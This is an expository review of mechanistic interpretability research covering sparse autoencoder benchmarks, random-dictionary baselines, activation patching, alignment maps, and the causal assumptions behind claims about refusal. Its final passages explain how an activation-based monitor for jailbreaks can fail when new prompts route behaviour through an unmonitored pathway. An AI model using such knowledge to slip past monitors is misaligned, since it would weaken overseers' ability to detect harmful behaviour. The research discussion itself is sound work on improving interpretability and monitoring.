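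TopK was the best design in this test, but on GPT-2 it was less stable than JumpReLU. The two studies used different data, so this doesn't establish a trade-off, but it is a reason not to choose a design by agreement alone. TopK's success also depends on knowing how many latents should be active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active latents to 23.4% with 50.

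The main limitation Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge is that their synthetic features are active independently, unlike those in real networks. They argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. *SynthSAEBench* includes both random correlations and hierarchies among its 16,384 known features, which share 768 dimensions. In the hierarchies, which contain 10,880 of the features, a specific feature, such as a breed of dog, can be active only when its parent is, and alternatives under the same parent are never active together.

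The benchmark scores each latent by how well its activity matches that of the closest true feature. The F1 score combines the fraction of the latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained most of the information that the autoencoders missed. An unsupervised method might still be unable to find it, because it wouldn't have the labels that identified the features for the classifiers.

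SAEs that use matching pursuit had the best reconstruction. Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what remains unexplained. These SAEs had poor F1 scores, and their directions matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstruction but worsened their recovery of the true features. These SAEs seem to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed relatively poorly but recovered the true features best.

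Adding stronger correlations made the SAEs explain more variance but slightly lowered their F1 scores, which supports what Korznikov and colleagues expected. But the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so none could have given every feature its own latent. The benchmark's creators chose this deliberately because they assume that SAEs for language models are also too small. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and that some real features may not be single directions.

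### Can standard tests recognise a random dictionary?

For real activations, researchers rely on indirect tests, such as whether a language model can describe what a latent responds to. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. They used three baselines, mainly on Gemma 2 2B:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
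- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights and learns only activation thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder may adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version performed almost as well as the fully trained SAE. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It matched or beat the trained SAE at editing facts through the latents. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance, and their editing scores were around 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few latents can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Both scored 0.70 with a single latent, while guessing would score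 0.50. Among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that direction, so the baseline's good scores may partly reflect real learning. Comparing seeds could still show that its latents depend on their random starting points. If two latents with unrelated starting points moved towards the same perpendicular feature as far as the 0.8 limit allows, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold.

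Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the latents could still receive plausible automatic descriptions. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average scores were similar to those for trained transformers in several of the settings tested. Even a random network passes on information about the words in its input, and an SAE can pick that up. A good description therefore isn't evidence that the network learned the feature.

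Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this test with a randomly initialised GPT-2. The descriptions again scored well, but the share of stable latents collapsed, whereas for SAEs on the trained GPT-2 it stayed large across a wide range of thresholds. Measuring agreement between runs can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the description scores.

### Do benchmark scores track the truth?

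*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, which he co-wrote and whose true features are known. He then compared the SAEs' benchmark scores with the similarity between their directions and the true feature directions.

Sparse probing did best. Its rank correlation with true quality was about 0.5 to 0.9 for features that the SAEs were large enough to include, depending on the task and the number of latents. But it can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation is compatible with the success of the frozen decoders, because a score can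 rise with quality among trained SAEs and still be high for a very large random dictionary.

Two other tests failed. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most important for one concept and checks whether related concepts stay intact. At the standard setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether deleting latents can correct a classifier that relies on a misleading clue. At the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 latents instead of 10, its correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 latents deleted, scores on both tests fell during training.

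Chanin also trained four variants of one autoencoder design on Gemma, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which was a poor guide to recovery in the synthetic experiments. He used only one language model, and a test that passes his checks on synthetic data may still fail on real activations. Two of the six measures, automatic descriptions and the fact-editing test, could not be compared with known features because they need real text or a real language model.

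## Can interventions on a model show which features it uses?

A latent can reappear in every training run and have a clear description even if the network doesn't use it. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and observe what happens to the output.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input and store the activations of some component, such as a layer or a single direction within it. They then run the network on a second input, replace that component's activations with the stored ones, and let the later layers run as usual. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the patched activations can influence the answer. Steering, a simpler method, adds a multiple αv of a fixed direction v to the activations to test whether the behaviour changes with α.

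Observing a model's activations can't by itself show which features the model uses. Suppose that two neurons, a and c, both store a number x, but the output depends only on c. A probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on activations) can predict x equally well from either neuron, but only changing c affects the output.

### Three claims about refusal

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's refusals to distinguish claims that researchers often confuse. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies. The notation do(h := h̃) means that a researcher sets the activations to h̃.

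- Refusal can be decoded from the layer if p(y | h) differs from p(y). A probe can establish this, but an earlier layer might influence both h and the refusal, in which case h need not have any effect itself.
- Changing the layer changes refusal if p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y). This takes an experiment. The result holds for the tested prompts and doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).
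- A given change would have altered a particular answer. The model complied with one harmful prompt, and the claim is that it would have refused this same prompt if its activations had been h̃.

The three claims correspond to the levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual. An average effect isn't enough to determine whether the third claim is true. If an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts, 20 prompts may have switched from compliance to refusal, or 40 may have done so while another 20 switched from refusal to compliance.

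Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For a single prompt this seems too pessimistic, because anyone with the model's weights can rerun the prompt with changed activations and the same random choices. It is harder to decide what to change and what to hold fixed, since later layers may respond in ways that hide a component's usual role. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues leave open when patching activations gives the right counterfactual answer.

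They also warn that patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the output without showing that it is necessary. If a model refuses whenever either of two detectors is active, switching one on causes a refusal, but switching it off has no effect on a prompt that activates both. A researcher who ran only the first experiment could easily describe that detector as the only refusal mechanism.

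### A perfect patch through the wrong neurons

A patch can also succeed by using a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned about such cases, and three neurons are enough to construct one. Let

a = x, b = 0, c = x and output = c + 2b

On normal inputs b is always zero, so the output is x and depends only on c. We then patch the activations only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between a and b.

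For the inputs 1 and 5, the activations (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second input into the first raises a and b by 2 each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 1 + 2 · 2 = 5, the same as for the second input. This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction passes the test even though the patch never changes c. A warning sign is that b = 2 never occurs on a normal input.

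### Counting the explanations that pass

How many explanations can pass such tests? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this in steps, including

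(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

An explanation has to specify which intermediate steps the network computes and which neurons compute them.

One approach starts with a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when the rest is removed. The researcher then looks for logic gates consistent with the activations of the circuit's neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

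The other approach starts with an algorithm and tests it with interchange interventions. In the first formula, for example, replacing the value of "A or B" for inputs (0, 0) with its value for (1, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1. If certain neurons represent "A or B", replacing their activations for (0, 0) with those for (1, 0) should change the network's output in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. For just two candidate algorithms, the search found 159 ways of assigning the intermediate steps to neurons with 100% accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

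The 159 assignments are more relevant here than the circuit counts, which rely only on outputs and recorded activations. But the conflict may be smaller than that number implies, because Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two locations as two incompatible explanations. A network may compute a value in one layer and copy it to the next, in which case both locations are correct. The finding that two different algorithms passed every test is harder to dismiss.

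As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

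XOR is an unusually weak test because, apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to about four. A language model performs far more tasks but is also far larger, and these experiments don't show which difference would matter more. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

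### When the map does the work

The search for XOR assigned each intermediate step to particular neurons, but language models often spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. An interchange intervention then has three steps:

1. Apply φ to the activations for both inputs.
2. Replace some of the first input's coordinates with the second input's.
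3. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the network continue from the resulting activations.

Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's outputs after such swaps match those of a chosen algorithm. Researchers normally restrict φ to rotations and reflections.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

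- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

This is because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so φ can give them a coordinate that contains the value the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no real input produces. Where φ⁻¹ sends this combination is still undetermined, so we can choose activations that produce the algorithm's answer, which exist by the third condition.

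The experiments show that researchers can learn such maps even for networks that don't meet the last condition. In one task, a language model has to complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The chosen algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear φ, the interchange accuracy on held-out examples was 100% for models with random weights. An untrained model has no algorithm for finding the right name, so φ must have supplied the algorithm.

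Linear maps were more informative than nonlinear ones. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rose with its performance, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear explanation but admit they can't justify this preference formally. The three-neuron example also used a single linear direction, so linearity alone doesn't guarantee the right explanation.

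### How far the parallel with latent factors goes

The argument resembles the impossibility theorem for latent factors, with activations in place of factors. In both cases, too many descriptions are possible if we allow every invertible function, and restricting the functions rules out many of them.

Interventions on a model don't remove the ambiguity because each candidate φ defines its own interventions. Unplugging a heater is the same physical act whichever latents an autoencoder has learned, so interventions on the world's factors can rule out wrong codes. Inside a network, however, "changing the variable for name order" means changing whichever coordinate φ assigns to that variable.

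The two cases differ when researchers test the map on new inputs. Under the theorem on latent factors, more observations of the same kind can never show that a model is wrong, but a learned alignment map can fail. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, interchange accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for all inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample. Success on truly new inputs is therefore evidence for an explanation, though it doesn't prove that the explanation is unique.

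Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without specifying what it is. They create variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, then measure how closely the representations match after a linear map. The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant than to the other model, and 1 if this is true only half the time, because the representations then don't distinguish the two models.

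On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. A researcher might therefore analyse a small Pythia model and apply the result to a larger one. But the method requires knowing which components don't matter, and for this test Sun and Toneva took the circuits from those earlier studies. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the score. A high score also doesn't show which algorithm the models share.

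### Learning from differences between texts

Another way to narrow the possibilities is to change the training data. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* proposes a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which reconstructs the difference between the activations for two texts instead of the activations themselves. It assumes that activations are linear in the underlying concepts, z = Ac. The difference between two texts is then

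z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

Concepts that are the same in both texts cancel out, so the model may have far more concepts than dimensions, as long as the number of concepts that ever change is no larger than the number of dimensions.

Suppose some pairs differ only in language and the rest only in tone. The differences then lie along two lines. A code with one latent per concept needs one active latent for each pair, while a code that mixes the concepts generally needs more. The method therefore looks for the code with the fewest active latents that still reconstructs every difference.

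The theorem guarantees that the concepts that change can be recovered, up to order and scale, if the pairs are varied enough. This means that for every concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together include changes in all the others. The concepts may be correlated, and with three or more concepts, every pair may differ in all but one of them. When the concepts are recovered, each latent's decoder direction is a steering vector for a single concept.

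If language and tone always change together, but by independently varying amounts, the differences fill a plane. Almost every difference then needs two latents whichever axes one chooses, so sparsity can't separate the concepts, even with more text that has the same pattern. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the same warning about sentiment and topic.

The guarantee can also fail when concepts usually, but not always, change together. The theorem requires changes that vary continuously, but some concepts, such as a text's language, switch between fixed values. Suppose two concepts have two values each, and 45% of texts have the first value of both, 45% have the second value of both, and 5% have each of the two mixed combinations. In random pairs of texts, both concepts differ 41% of the time and exactly one differs 18% of the time. The true code averages 1.00 active latents per pair. A code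 with one latent for changes in the same direction and another for changes in opposite directions averages only 0.77, so the sparsest code is wrong.

The experiments used activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the average correlation between matched latents and concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The Gemma Scope SAEs are ordinary SAEs, and the linear probes had access to the labels.

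| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's largest advantage was on correlated concepts, but each pair in that dataset differed in at most one of the two concepts, which avoids the problem just described. It barely outperformed an ordinary SAE on refusal. The theorem also assumes that the number of latents equals the number of changing concepts, but nobody knows that number for ordinary text. With more latents than that, steering became more accurate even though the correlation with the true concepts fell substantially, so better steering doesn't always mean better recovery of the concepts.

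### Stating the assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a reporting rule modelled on econometrics. Researchers should state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

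Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway. In the example with three neurons, stating this assumption would give the researcher a reason to check b. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the dictionary matches the model's own features and that these features can't be divided further. Lin and Liu summarise their argument as "validation is not identification", meaning that a high score on a test doesn't show that the conditions needed for a causal claim are met.

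Their audit of ten papers found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a test score as causal support without distinguishing the two. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section. However, its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one. The first audit is better evidence, although it used a small, hand-picked sample and a single coder. In a separate pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This judgment depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

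Disclosing an assumption shows other researchers which experiment could overturn the claim. The assumption may still be false, and some assumptions are very hard to test.

### Can a feature be useful without being unique?

Some researchers reply that uniqueness is the wrong standard. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend judging interpretability methods by how well they do on measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. By that standard, the direction in the three-neuron example is a good way to control the network, because intervening on it can set the output to any chosen value, whether or not the network normally uses that direction.

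Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are useful for finding unknown concepts. They acknowledge that simpler methods often do better when the concept is known in advance. In one study with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the original activations. In another, prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model more effectively than an SAE did. But these methods require someone to name the concept first, whereas an SAE can produce a long list of candidates. A researcher might use that list to find, for example, which themes in news headlines predict engagement.

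Using an SAE to generate hypotheses doesn't require a unique dictionary. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, one can test this on new headlines without the SAE. A second SAE with different latents might suggest other hypotheses, which would be an advantage. The lack of uniqueness matters more when a search finds nothing, because a single SAE can miss meaningful features that another run finds. An audit that finds no latent for a harmful bias therefore isn't good evidence that the model lacks that bias.

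A method that works on one set of inputs may also fail on others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite cases in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working on paraphrased prompts, and probes based on SAEs failed on data unlike their training data. The same could happen with neurons a and c. A monitor that reads a predicts the output perfectly as long as both neurons store x. If a new kind of prompt changes c but not a, the output will change but the monitor's prediction won't. The researcher couldn't have foreseen this from earlier inputs, because the two neurons were indistinguishable on all of them.

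Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that knowing the assumptions behind a feature makes such failures predictable, but that requires checking whether the assumptions still hold in the new setting. For a monitor meant to catch unfamiliar jailbreaks, the relevant prompts may not exist yet. A patching experiment that separates a from c would help before deployment, because the researcher would then monitor c instead. It can't, however, rule out a third pathway that becomes active only on those prompts.
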